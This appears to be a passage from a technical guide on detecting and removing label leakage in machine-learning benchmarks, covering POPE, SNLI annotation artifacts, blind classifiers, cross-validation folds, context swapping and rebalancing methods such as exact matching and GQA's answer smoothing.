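Li, Du and colleagues (2023) had a different reason for not drawing absent objects evenly when they built POPE. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, they found that about half of the objects that models wrongly reported in image descriptions were among the ten most frequent in COCO, the photo collection they used. Models also tended to wrongly report objects that usually appear with those in the picture, such as a keyboard with a laptop. So besides a random version, the researchers made two versions that ask about absent objects a model is likely to report. All three versions use the same "yes" questions.

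The table shows how each version picks three absent objects per image, with the accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best model they tested. The last two columns come from *RePOPE*, for which two people checked the labels again:

| Version | Absent objects it asks about | InstructBLIP | Wrong "no" labels | Unclear "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any | 88.7% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Popular | the most frequent in the collection | 81.4% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
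| Adversarial | those most often seen with the objects present | 74.4% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The popular version makes the questions harder, but it reverses the cue from object frequency instead of removing it. In the invented benchmark, suppose the false statement always names the most frequent object that is absent. The most frequent object overall is in half of the images. Statements about it are false for all 5,000 images that lack it and true for 1,250 others, so only 20% of them are true. An object in 1% of the images is practically never the most frequent absent one, so statements about it are almost always true. If the four common objects occur independently of one another, a guesser that answers "false" for them and "true" for everything else scores 72%, nearly as much as the opposite rule scored with random drawing.

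The same must hold for POPE itself. In the popular version, a "no" question can be about the tenth most frequent object only if at least seven of the nine more frequent ones are in the photograph, which will rarely happen. A question about anything rarer almost certainly has the answer "yes". The adversarial version probably has a similar bias, since objects that are common overall also often appear alongside others.

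Part of the drop in scores from the random version to the popular one could come from the cue changing direction. A model that answers by how common an object is whenever it can't make out the picture gains from the cue in the random version and loses by it in the popular one. This complicates Li and colleagues' reading of the drop as evidence that models imagine frequent and expected objects.

Plausible absent objects also bring more labelling errors, as the table shows, because objects that usually appear together are more likely to be in the picture unnoticed. *RePOPE* found even more problems with the "yes" questions, where 9.3% of labels were wrong and 13.8% were unclear. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models. Removing the unclear items and correcting the rest also upset the even split between "yes" and "no" answers. The random version now has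 1,159 "yes" items and 1,615 "no" items, so always answering "no" scores 58%.

*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* examines how evaluators read the answer from the model. Some code compares the model's scores for two vocabulary entries, "yes" and "no", but LLaVA-1.5-7B always answers with different entries, which start with a space and a capital letter. POPE's main measure, F1, combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects the model finds. Always answering "yes" gives 66.7. Comparing the wrong entries lowered the model's F1 on the adversarial version from 82.2 to 76.1. It also widened the gap between the random and adversarial versions from 4.9 to 7.9 points, so the apparent effect of choosing harder objects depends partly on the scoring code.

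DASH-B, a successor to POPE from *DASH* (2025), avoids this cue through its choice of images. For each of 70 objects, it has as many images with the object as without it, so the object's name alone doesn't help in guessing the answer.

### Writers who know which label they are writing for

Human writers leave cues of another kind when they are told which label to write for. The best-studied case is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), workers saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. They wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave an example of each for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

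Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the original captions. It chose the right one of the three labels 67% of the time, where always giving the commonest label scored 34%. They traced several of the cues to the examples in the instructions:

| Label | Example in the instructions | Common in the workers' sentences |
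|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | "There are animals outdoors." | general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", vague numbers |
| Might be true | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | purposes and causes, added adjectives |
| Definitely false | "The pets are sitting on a couch." | other activities or places, negations |

Length was also a cue. Sentences that might be true had a median length of 9 tokens, while 60% of the definitely true ones had 7 or fewer. Many workers seem to have written definitely true sentences by deleting words from the caption, and possibly true ones by adding a detail it didn't mention.

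Better examples would have removed some of these cues but not all. The example of a false sentence contains no negation, yet "nobody", "no" and "never" were strong signs that a sentence was false. Workers apparently found this shortcut on their own. Poliak and colleagues explain the word "sleeping" similarly, since most of the photos show people doing something and being asleep contradicts almost any activity.

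Negation can signal a false statement in one benchmark and a true one in another. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used six features of the answers' wording to tell true answers from false ones. Their accuracy fell from 68.9% to 62.5% when they left out the number of negations, and leaving out any other single feature lowered it much less. A benchmark builder therefore can't rely on a standard list of suspicious words and has to count how often each word appears in true and false statements.

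Having people judge statements instead of writing them to order might reduce label leakage, but Poliak and colleagues' comparison of ten datasets does not settle whether it does. In three of the five datasets for which people only judged the sentences, their blind classifier did no better than always giving the most common label. In SNLI, where people wrote the sentences, it did twice as well as this baseline. But the four datasets where it did no better than the baseline are also the smallest of the ten, with between 3,400 and 10,000 items, compared with 550,000 in SNLI, so the classifier may have had too little to learn from. Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction.

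### Rules that treat true and false statements differently

A rule can produce a cue by creating a certain wording for only one label, as the dialogue rules did with negated colours. A subtler fault is to edit the false statements more roughly than the true ones. FN+, a dataset in Poliak and colleagues' comparison, replaces a word in a sentence and labels the result as following from the original only if people had judged the new word a good paraphrase. "That is the way the system works" becomes the true "That is the way the framework works" and the false, ungrammatical "That is the way the system creations".

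If false sentences are ungrammatical, a classifier can learn to recognise them by their grammar. In samples of 50 sentences, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of those the blind classifier correctly labelled true were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it correctly labelled false. Almost all of the classifier's advantage over always guessing the most common label came from the false sentences. A benchmark builder can spot this fault by reading a few dozen true statements and a few dozen false ones without their context.

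Making true and false statements in the same way helps keep their wording from revealing the label. Another of the datasets, DPR, takes a sentence such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient" and replaces "they" with either "dogs" or "people". Both versions are grammatical and use the same words, and the blind classifier scored 49.95%. A current language model may score higher, however, because each statement contains nearly all of the original sentence and the model can predict which of the two is more likely to be obedient.

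### Language models as writers

Language models now write most such statements because they are cheap and fast, but they can leave stronger cues than people do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A blind classifier chose the correct label out of three for 86–96% of the models' sentences and 72% of the workers'.

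The models reused phrases far more than a crowd of people would. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times among GPT-4's roughly 134,000 training sentences, usually to contradict what the people in the caption were doing. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" in the same way. Some words also came from the instructions. "There", the first word of the example of a true sentence, became a sign of true sentences in GPT-4's and Mistral's sets. Two of the words that marked Llama's possible sentences, "someone" and "catch", appear in the example for that label.

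Checking whether labels are correct doesn't reveal leakage. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. But GPT-4's labels were easy to guess from its sentences without the caption.

A benchmark can also leak because its true and false statements have different authors. MedHallu pairs true answers to medical questions, written by people, with false ones written by a language model. Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MedFabric*, told the two apart with 80.4% accuracy from stylistic features such as sentence length and punctuation, and with 88.1% accuracy from the words used. Namjoo and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of 71% on MedHallu and their six features together gave 82%, so making the answers equally long would not be enough to remove the leak.

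To address this, Kwok and colleagues had one model write both the true and false answers. GPT-4o first reworded the human answer, then made a false version of it, usually by changing a single fact such as a dose or drug name. When they compared the false versions with the original human answers, style still distinguished true from false with 71.6% accuracy. When they used the reworded answers instead of the originals, accuracy fell to 41.7% based on style and 31.0% based on the words used.

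A classifier that finds no cue should score about 50%. These scores are far lower, probably because the two answers in a pair are almost identical. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the classifier gives the test answer the label of its near-copy, which is always wrong. Namjoo and colleagues avoided this by keeping each pair together when they split the data. The low scores are good evidence that the difference in style has mostly gone, but they don't measure how much is left. Kwok and colleagues report that a small cue remains because some of the false answers are longer, with an added clause.

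Small changes also make it harder to be sure that a false answer is false. Three annotators with biomedical training checked 120 of the 646 pairs. After a second look at the disputed pairs, 85.8% of the false answers contained a real error. Most of the others added something that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted.

### Tracing a cue to its cause

| Cause | Visible symptom | First repair to try |
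|---|---|---|
| Writers see the image | Questions about whether something is there are nearly always true | Ask each question about other images as well |
| Absent objects drawn evenly | Common objects mostly true, rare ones mostly false | Give each object as many false statements as true ones |
| Absent objects drawn by frequency or co-occurrence | Common objects often false, rare ones almost always true | Use the same quotas, and recheck the "no" labels |
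| Writers know the label | Negations, general words or length go with one label | Vary the examples, or have people judge statements instead |
| A rule serves only one label | Some wordings never occur with the other label | Add the missing rule or drop the statements |
| Rough edits to false statements | False statements are ungrammatical | Edit true and false statements in the same way |
| A language model writes to order | Stock phrases and words from the prompt | Count phrases by label and change the prompt |
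| True and false statements have different authors | Differences in length and style | Have one author write both |

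## Measuring how much the wording gives away

A builder who suspects one of the causes in the table above can check for its symptom directly, but a benchmark may also contain cues that nobody expected. An audit therefore starts with simple counts and then uses classifiers trained to find patterns that nobody specified. The last step is to identify the cues the classifiers used, because the repair depends on them.

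### Counting labels by statement and by word

The builder first counts the true and false items overall. These counts give the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer, which every later result must exceed. Next, the builder groups identical statements, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and counts the labels in each group. For statements made from templates, these counts are used directly in the leakage formula from the first section. The builder should also count labels by object and by question type.

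Freely written statements seldom repeat, so for these the builder has to count words instead. Let N be the number of statements, count(w) the number that contain the word w, and count(w, label) the number that contain it and have a given label. The simplest measure is the share of a word's statements that have the label:

p(label | w) = count(w, label) / count(w)

Local mutual information (LMI) also takes into account how common the word is:

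LMI(w, label) = [ count(w, label) / N ] × ln[ p(label | w) / p(label) ]

A third approach uses two numbers. Productivity is how often a guesser would be right by always giving the word's more common label, and coverage is the share of statements that contain the word:

productivity(w) = max[ p(true | w), p(false | w) ]

coverage(w) = count(w) / N

The table shows four words in an invented benchmark with 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements. The last column gives the accuracy of answering "false" whenever the word appears and "true" otherwise.

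| Word | True | False | Productivity | Coverage | LMI with "false" | Accuracy from this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 60 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.056 | 59.0% |
| "never" | 1 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 50.9% |
| "unicycle" | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50.1% |
| "the" | 780 | 820 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 52.0% |

For all four words, productivity equals p(false | w). It is highest for "unicycle", which occurs only twice and would have a 1 in 2 chance of getting the same label both times. In a large vocabulary, some more common words will also always have the same label by chance. A word that appears in ten statements has a 1 in 512 chance of this, so among 5,000 such words about ten would look like perfect cues.

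LMI correctly puts "not" first, but it also ranks "the" above "never". The 780 to 820 split for "the" could easily arise by chance, while a split as uneven as the 1 to 19 for "never" would arise by chance only about once in 25,000 times. A builder who ranks words by LMI should therefore also test whether each imbalance is larger than chance would produce.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) introduced productivity and coverage. Niven and Kao studied a test in which a model must choose which of two statements completes an argument, so they counted only the items in which a word appears in one option and not the other. "Not" appeared in just one option in 64% of items (its coverage), and that option was right in 61% of those items (its productivity).

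Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022) adapted the measures to single claims in a Czech translation of FEVER, a large fact-checking benchmark based on Wikipedia. If 70% of claims had the same label, even words unrelated to the label would have a productivity of about 0.7, so they averaged the results over ten random subsamples with balanced labels. They ranked the cues by the harmonic mean of productivity and coverage, which works poorly. The top word is "je" ("is"), which appears in 24% of claims but has a productivity of 0.34, barely above the 0.33 expected by chance with three labels. "Není" ("is not") ranks 21st because it appears in only 2% of claims, even though its productivity is 0.91.

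A better ranking multiplies each word's coverage by how far its productivity exceeds chance. The product is the accuracy a guesser gains on the claims that contain the word, about 1.2 percentage points for "is not" and about 0.2 for "is".

None of these measures can detect cues that depend on sentence length, word order or combinations of words. In Niven and Kao's test set, for example, the option with "not" was right only 52% of the time, so choosing it whenever possible and otherwise tossing a coin would score 51.5%. But BERT, a language model that they trained on the options without the rest of the argument, scored 65.6% on average and 71.2% in its best run.

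### Training blind classifiers

The next step is to train several kinds of blind classifier. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words of a statement but not their order, trains in seconds and shows which words it relies on. Another kind uses a few hand-chosen features such as length, and Namjoo and colleagues needed only six to find a leak in TruthfulQA. A fine-tuned language model can also use word order and combinations of words. The builder should train each classifier several times with different random starting points, because one that fails to learn would miss any leak. Niven and Kao's BERT failed to learn in 5 of 20 runs on their 1,210 training items.

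The smaller the test set, the harder it is to tell whether a score is better than guessing. On 400 items with balanced labels, guessing will score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, and on 10,000 items between 49% and 51%. Reports should give accuracy separately for true and false statements, because a classifier that has learned nothing often gives nearly every statement the same answer.

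The builder can find the cues responsible by looking at the words with the largest weights, deleting a suspected cue and retraining the classifier. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, did this for a benchmark in which a model must find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. The benchmark's makers had inserted the errors themselves. In 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, a simple word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation identified the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1 identified it in 58.8% of runs when it could read the whole run.

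The classifier still scored 98.4% after Xu and Gao deleted phrases such as "repetitive loop", which recurred in the faulty steps and seemed the obvious cue. Its largest weights were on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". Accuracy fell to 21.2% only when Xu and Gao removed all of the agent's written reasoning. A benchmark builder who deleted the conspicuous phrases without retraining the classifier would have wrongly thought the leak was fixed.

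### The audit that missed the cues in FOIL-COCO

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) introduced FOIL-COCO in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*. The task is to decide whether a caption correctly describes a photograph. They made the false captions by replacing one noun in a human-written caption with another from the same broad category, such as "dog" with "cat". To guard against language bias, they chose replacements that named something absent from the photograph and used different pairs of original and replacement words in the training and test sets. They also kept only one false caption per photograph, the one to which an image-captioning system assigned the highest probability.

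They then trained a blind classifier on the captions using an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word. It scored 55.62%, and they concluded that "language bias is minimal".

A year later, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, obtained very different results without the images:

| Blind classifier | Overall | Correct captions | False captions |
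|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2017 | 55.62% | 86.20% | 25.04% |
| LSTM, 2018 | 85.07% | 85.52% | 84.66% |
| Bag of words, 2018 | 89.33% | 88.32% | 90.34% |

People who saw the photographs scored 92.89% by majority vote. The bag-of-words classifier came within four points of that without using the photographs. Adding standard image features lowered its score slightly, to 88.42%.

Madhyastha and colleagues then estimated how much each word contributed to the bag-of-words classifier's predictions. For 96.56% of the test set, the most important word was the one that had been swapped in. In their example, "person on ball on sidewalk", the classifier correctly labelled the caption as false mainly because of "ball".

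This is probably because people mention some objects in captions more often than the procedure used them as replacements, and others less often. Using different word pairs for training and testing didn't prevent this, because the same replacement word could appear in both sets. If "cat" replaced "dog" in the training set and "bird" in the test set, a classifier would only have to learn that "cat" is often a replacement. Of the 73 words in the vocabulary, 70 served as replacements in the training set and 71 in the test set.

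The LSTM in the 2017 audit must have missed these cues because of a problem in its training or setup, since another LSTM found them a year later. The separate scores for correct and false captions were a warning sign. The first LSTM accepted 86% of correct captions but also 75% of false ones, so it had learned little beyond labelling most captions "correct".

To check that a blind classifier can detect leakage, a builder can plant a cue in a copy of the benchmark. If 20% of the false statements and none of the true ones contain the added word "clearly", a guesser can score 60% from that word alone. A classifier that scores close to 50% on this copy is too weak for its result on the real benchmark to be informative. Madhyastha and colleagues could not detect a language bias in related datasets that replace verbs, adjectives, adverbs or prepositions, but without such a check this is only weak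 evidence that those datasets have no bias.

### Training on the test set's own text

Many current benchmarks come with a test set but no training set, so the usual blind test is to give an existing model the questions without the images. This measures what the model can already answer, but not what it could answer after learning the benchmark's patterns.

Brown and colleagues measure the second with their Test-set Stress-Test, first published in November 2025 and since revised. They divide the test questions into five parts, called folds, then train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four folds and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with each fold held out in turn, so the model answers every question without having trained on it. From the resulting score, they subtract the model's zero-shot score, which is its score before any of this training.

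The table below gives the revised results. The Qwen scores are the average probability the model gave to the correct option or, for questions that ask for a number, how close its answer was. The GPT-4o column gives ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions without images, so it isn't directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Qwen, zero-shot | Qwen, trained on other folds | Difference | GPT-4o, blind |
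|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

Comparing a model's blind score before and after training on the benchmark's other questions helps separate patterns in the benchmark from knowledge the model already had. GPT-4o correctly answered more than half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, but Qwen gained almost nothing from training on the other questions. MMMU's blind scores therefore come mostly from knowledge of the college subjects it covers. In VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which generate questions from templates, much of the leak comes from patterns in the questions and answers. The two kinds of leak need different repairs, because rebalancing the answers doesn't stop a model from using what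 it already knows.

A zero-shot test can also miss a leak. Qwen scored 25.5 zero-shot on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, whose makers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the images. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by only 5.4.

The patterns in VSI-Bench are simple. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". To predict an object's size, a classifier based on hand-chosen features relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object in the other questions, since objects such as dishwashers barely vary in size. Brown and colleagues used scores from such audits when they pruned VSI-Bench.

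A model under evaluation can exploit these patterns even if it never sees the answers to the other test questions, because developers often train models on data from the same source as the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions that they generated with VSI-Bench's templates from other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them, so it would have made most of its apparent progress in spatial reasoning without any videos.

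The size of the difference depends on choices made in the audit. On MMMU it is −0.7 points when measured by probability but +5.4 when measured by accuracy. On CV-Bench it rises from 13.1 to about 18.4 if answers in the wrong format count as wrong instead of as random guesses. A difference of a few points is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between the template-based benchmarks and MMMU is too large to come from these choices. Testing VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor.

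### Keeping related items in the same fold

Dividing the questions into folds at random can inflate the estimate of the leak when several questions concern the same image or scene. A classifier may learn the order in which objects appear in a video from the answer to one question, then use it to answer another question about the same video. The model under evaluation doesn't have the answers to other questions, so it can't do the same.

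Brown and colleagues therefore also tried grouped folds, which keep all questions about a scene together. Their feature-based classifier's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because of questions about the order in which objects appear. The language model's gain barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned applied to scenes it hadn't seen. They recommend reporting both results.

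The builder must also calculate any feature that uses the correct answers, such as the average size of dishwashers, from the training folds only. To check this, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold, which should leave all of that fold's features unchanged.

With matched true and false statements, random folds cause the opposite error, which probably explains the below-chance scores on MedFabric's reworded answers. Suppose that every statement in a benchmark occurs exactly twice, once labelled true and once labelled false, so that the wording reveals nothing. With five random folds, the matching copy of a held-out statement is in the training data about 80% of the time, and a classifier that memorises its training data then gives the wrong label. In the other 20% of cases both copies are in the held-out fold and the classifier has to guess. Its expected accuracy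 is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

A score of 10% looks alarming, but it comes entirely from the folds.

A score of 50% can be more misleading, because this effect can hide a real leak. If a classifier scores 10% on the half of a benchmark made up of such pairs and 90% on the other half, where the wording leaks the label, its overall score is 50%. Keeping each pair in the same fold prevents this, because the classifier then gives both copies the same answer and is right about exactly one of them.

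### What a blind test cannot detect

Even a strong blind classifier with correct folds can find cues only in the part of the input it sees. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding such weaknesses, notes that a score near chance does not guarantee that a dataset is free of cues.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrated this by adding one code word to the context and another to the statement in items from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Neither code word reveals the label by itself, but together they determine it. A classifier that looks for the code in only one of the sentences does no better than chance, while a model that sees both can label every item correctly without understanding either sentence.

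Something similar could happen by accident in a benchmark with photographs. Suppose one camera took the photographs for true zebra statements and false toaster statements, and another took those for false zebra statements and true toaster statements. Neither the statement nor the camera alone gives any hint of the answer. But a model that can tell the cameras apart by image quality could combine the two and judge every statement correctly without recognising a zebra or a toaster.

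Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the original SNLI. Their blind classifier scored 70.10%. Adding only the last noun of the context raised the score to 74.6%, which corrected about 15% of its errors. In one example, the statement is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". That noun was enough for the classifier to label the statement false without having read that the boy was smiling, probably because children near cameras in the training captions are usually smiling.

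The instructions given to a blind model also affect how much leakage a test can detect. In the blind runs of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, the prompt instructed the model to say when it lacked information and not to guess. It still gave the right answer at least once in three attempts on 67 of the 522 tasks. One question asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the model correctly answered a flash flood or mudflow. The 6.6% probably understates the leakage, because a model optimized for a high score will guess. A builder auditing a benchmark should therefore require an answer to every question.

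### Swapping the context between items

A builder can replace an item's context with that of another item instead of removing it. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, prefer this because a blank image is unlike a model's normal input and may make the model behave unpredictably. They gave three models of different sizes the questions from 23 visual benchmarks with images from other items, and then the original images with questions from other items. In each case, they took the models' majority answer.

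The models needed both the right image and the right question to do better than chance in only four of the 23 benchmarks. In many others, the image and the answer options were enough. In one example, the models identified a symbiotic relationship between two animals even though the question had been replaced with one about the location of a giraffe. Several benchmarks meant to prevent guessing from the text had answers that were easy to guess from the image.

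POPE is one of the four, although its object names leak answers, as described earlier. Both findings can be correct, because a model that hasn't trained on POPE's questions has no direct way to learn how often the answer for each object is "yes", while a blind classifier trained on some of them could. Swapping can therefore supplement trained blind classifiers but not replace them.

Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, applies the same idea to benchmarks that supply written evidence. One of the two measures in this audit is the accuracy of predicting labels from simple features, such as the type of question, divided by the accuracy of the full model. The other is the drop in accuracy when each item receives another item's evidence:

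evidence effect = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with swapped evidence

To show that the first measure isn't enough, Shao constructed a version of HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. The simple features reached only 64.3% of the full model's accuracy, hardly better than always giving the most common label, so they revealed no serious leak. But the evidence effect was zero, and the full model did equally well with the wrong evidence. Shao found no existing benchmark with this pattern.

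A more ordinary version of HotpotQA also had an evidence effect close to zero, but for a different reason. Of its 600 test items, 578 have the same label, so the evidence could hardly make a difference. A classifier that saw only the questions scored 97.5%, but this does not indicate a severe leak, because it is only 1.2 points more than always giving that label.

The result also depends on the model used. On SNLI, a simple word-based classifier had an evidence effect of −1 point, which alone would suggest that the context is irrelevant, but four stronger language models had effects of 26 to 37 points. The simple classifier couldn't relate the two sentences to each other, so changing one of them didn't hurt its performance. A builder who finds no effect should repeat the test with a stronger model.

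A large effect isn't conclusive either. On FEVER, the four stronger models lost 63 to 68 points, which Shao treats as a clear sign that the evidence matters. But with swapped evidence, one of them declined to judge at least 1,980 of the 2,000 claims, which it could do just by noticing that the evidence was about something else. A model that used the evidence only to check the topic, and then decided between true and false from the wording of the claim, would show the same drop. Ruling this out requires swapped evidence that is about the same subject and leads to the opposite answer.

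### Whether a model uses the available cues

Models don't necessarily use the cues that a blind classifier finds. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare a model to a person who learns a task from examples that contain give-away cues. Someone who can't see the context has to rely on the cues, but someone who can see it may still learn to do the task properly.

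To test this, they trained a language model, RoBERTa, on SNLI and a related dataset. They selected test items that a blind classifier or a simple word-based one had answered correctly, and rewrote the context by hand so that the label changed. For example, the statement "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" is false in the original context, where she is walking the ox in a green field, but true in the edited one, where the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relied on the statement's wording would keep giving the old answer.

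RoBERTa was right about roughly three quarters of the 600 edited items, so it must have used the context for many of them. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on the 50 items where the edit turned a statement that might be true into one that was definitely true.

On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test items and about 73% on the edited ones. The wording may have misled it on some of the edited items, or the edited contexts may have been harder to understand. Editing the contexts of similar items without changing their labels would help separate the two explanations. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude, I think rightly, that a high blind score is a warning that models may be ignoring the context.

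Xu and Gao's 2026 audit tests more directly whether models use a cue. In 310 of the 311 text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning as the error was right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue to the end of the run but left the error where it was.

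| Model | Accuracy on the original runs | Points lost when the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's labels | 99.7–100% | 31–36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the benchmark's labels | 99.7–100% | 98–99 |

The added text lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points before the model was trained on the benchmark, so the text was not simply confusing. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had made little use of a cue that would have given them nearly perfect scores. The trained models relied on it heavily, and would have ranked more than 40 points ahead of those two by accuracy on the original runs.

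## Rebalancing by resampling on known features

Once an audit has identified a cue, the easiest repair is to resample the existing items, which means keeping, dropping or capping them until the cue no longer predicts the truth label. Resampling requires no new writing or labelling, but it works only for features that the builder can name and count, and it can't supply items that the benchmark lacks.

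### Exact matching

If the statements come from templates and recur often, the builder can reach the goal of P(true | s) = 0.5 exactly. Madureira and Schlangen did this for their training set, with a cap on common statements. The general procedure is:

1. Group the items by statement, ignoring capital letters and punctuation.
2. Count the true and the false items in each group, and call the smaller number m.
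3. If m is above a chosen cap, reduce it to the cap.
4. Keep m true and m false items, drawn at random, and drop the rest.

A statement that occurs with only one label has m = 0, so it disappears. With invented counts and a cap of 1,000 per label, the result is:

| Statement | True before | False before | True kept | False kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "there is a zebra" | 900 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| "it is sunny" | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
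| "the dog is not black" | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5,900 | 3,160 | 1,040 | 1,040 |

Before matching, the best blind guesser answers "true" to the first two statements and "false" to the third, and is right on 6,020 of 9,060 items (66.4%). After matching, it is right on 1,040 of 2,080 (50%). If the builder had only dropped true items at random until there were as many true items as false ones, the guesser would still have scored about 57%.

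Matching and capping removed 77% of the items. A builder can predict the part of this loss that comes from matching, because the smaller count in each group is the number of items that the best blind guesser gets wrong. Matching keeps twice that number, so without a cap

share of items kept = 2 × (1 − best blind accuracy)

In the example this is 67%, or 6,080 items. A benchmark whose wording allows 90% accuracy would keep only a fifth of its items.

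The cap removed the other 4,000 items, all about sunny weather. It is meant to keep common statements from dominating, but 1,000 is too high for that here. "It is sunny" made up 88% of the items before and makes up 96% now, because matching shrank the zebra group by an even larger proportion. A cap of 40 would give the two statements equal weight but leave only 160 items. The builder could instead keep the larger set, calculate the accuracy for each statement and report the average.

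The loss of "the dog is not black" is serious because it can mean losing a whole type of statement, which the count of 120 does not show. As in the dialogue study, open questions about colour produce only false negations. If the benchmark has no other source of negated colour statements, matching removes them all, and the benchmark no longer tests negated colours. A builder should therefore sort the dropped statements by type before accepting the result, because a type that is lost entirely can be restored only by adding new items.

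Matching also leaves just 80 zebra items, so a model's accuracy on them has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The builder can instead keep all 940 zebra items, calculate accuracy separately on the 900 true ones and the 40 false ones, and average the two figures. A guesser that always answers "true" gets 100% and 0%, which averages to 50%. If a model is equally accurate on true and false items, the margin of error is about 28% smaller than with the 80 matched items. This scoring doesn't help with one-sided statements, and it protects only those users of the benchmark who adopt it.

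To balance a second feature, such as dialogue turn, the builder has to group items by each combination of statement and turn. Each added feature splits the groups further and leaves fewer pairs. Matching should be the last step, because removing items afterward, such as those with wrong labels, can upset the balance.

### Smoothing the answers in GQA

Exact matching discards many questions when there are many possible answers. Making all apple colours equally common would cut each colour to the count of the rarest, and the benchmark would contain as many purple apples as red ones. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, chose a compromise for questions about photographs. They started with 22 million questions that a program had generated from descriptions of the contents of 113,000 photographs. They put each question into a broad group and a narrow one, such as "color" and "apple-color" for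 "What color is the apple?" They then made the answers more even, first within the broad groups and then within the narrow ones.

In each group, the procedure ranks the answers by frequency and works down the list. At every step, the answers it has reached so far are the head and the remaining ones are the tail. It drops questions from the head until

number of questions in the head / number in the tail ≤ b

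where b is a bound that the builder chooses. Further limits on the ratio between neighbouring answers keep the ranking the same, so red stays the most common colour for apples.

Suppose that 600 apples are red, 300 green and 100 yellow. At the first step, the ratio of red apples to the rest is 600/400, or 1.5. At the second, the ratio of red and green apples to yellow ones is 900/100, or 9. With b = 4, the number of red and green apples has to fall from 900 to 400. Reducing both colors in proportion leaves 267 red and 133 green apples.

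| Version | Red | Green | Yellow | Total | Best blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 | 60.0% |
| b = 6 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 700 | 57.1% |
| b = 4 | 267 | 133 | 100 | 500 | 53.4% |
| All equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 33.3% |

Smoothing suits open questions like this one, where the builder wants to weaken guessing without making the distribution of answers unrealistic. It helps little with true-or-false statements. With only two answers, the head is the more common one, and a blind guesser can score up to b/(b + 1) in each group, which is 60% for b = 1.5. Only b = 1 removes the leak, and then smoothing is the same as matching the labels in each group.

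Smoothing, removing near-duplicates and adjusting the mix of question types reduced GQA to 1.7 million questions. A blind classifier trained on them still scored 61.9% on questions with two possible answers. On questions about whether an object is present, it scored 74.3%, compared with 81.5% for the best model that saw the photographs. A guesser that gave the most common answer in each narrow group scored only 54.0% on the same questions. Most of the leak was therefore inside the groups, in wording that the group labels didn't capture. Hudson and Manning noticed that the best model did better on longer questions and suspected that the extra words contained hints.

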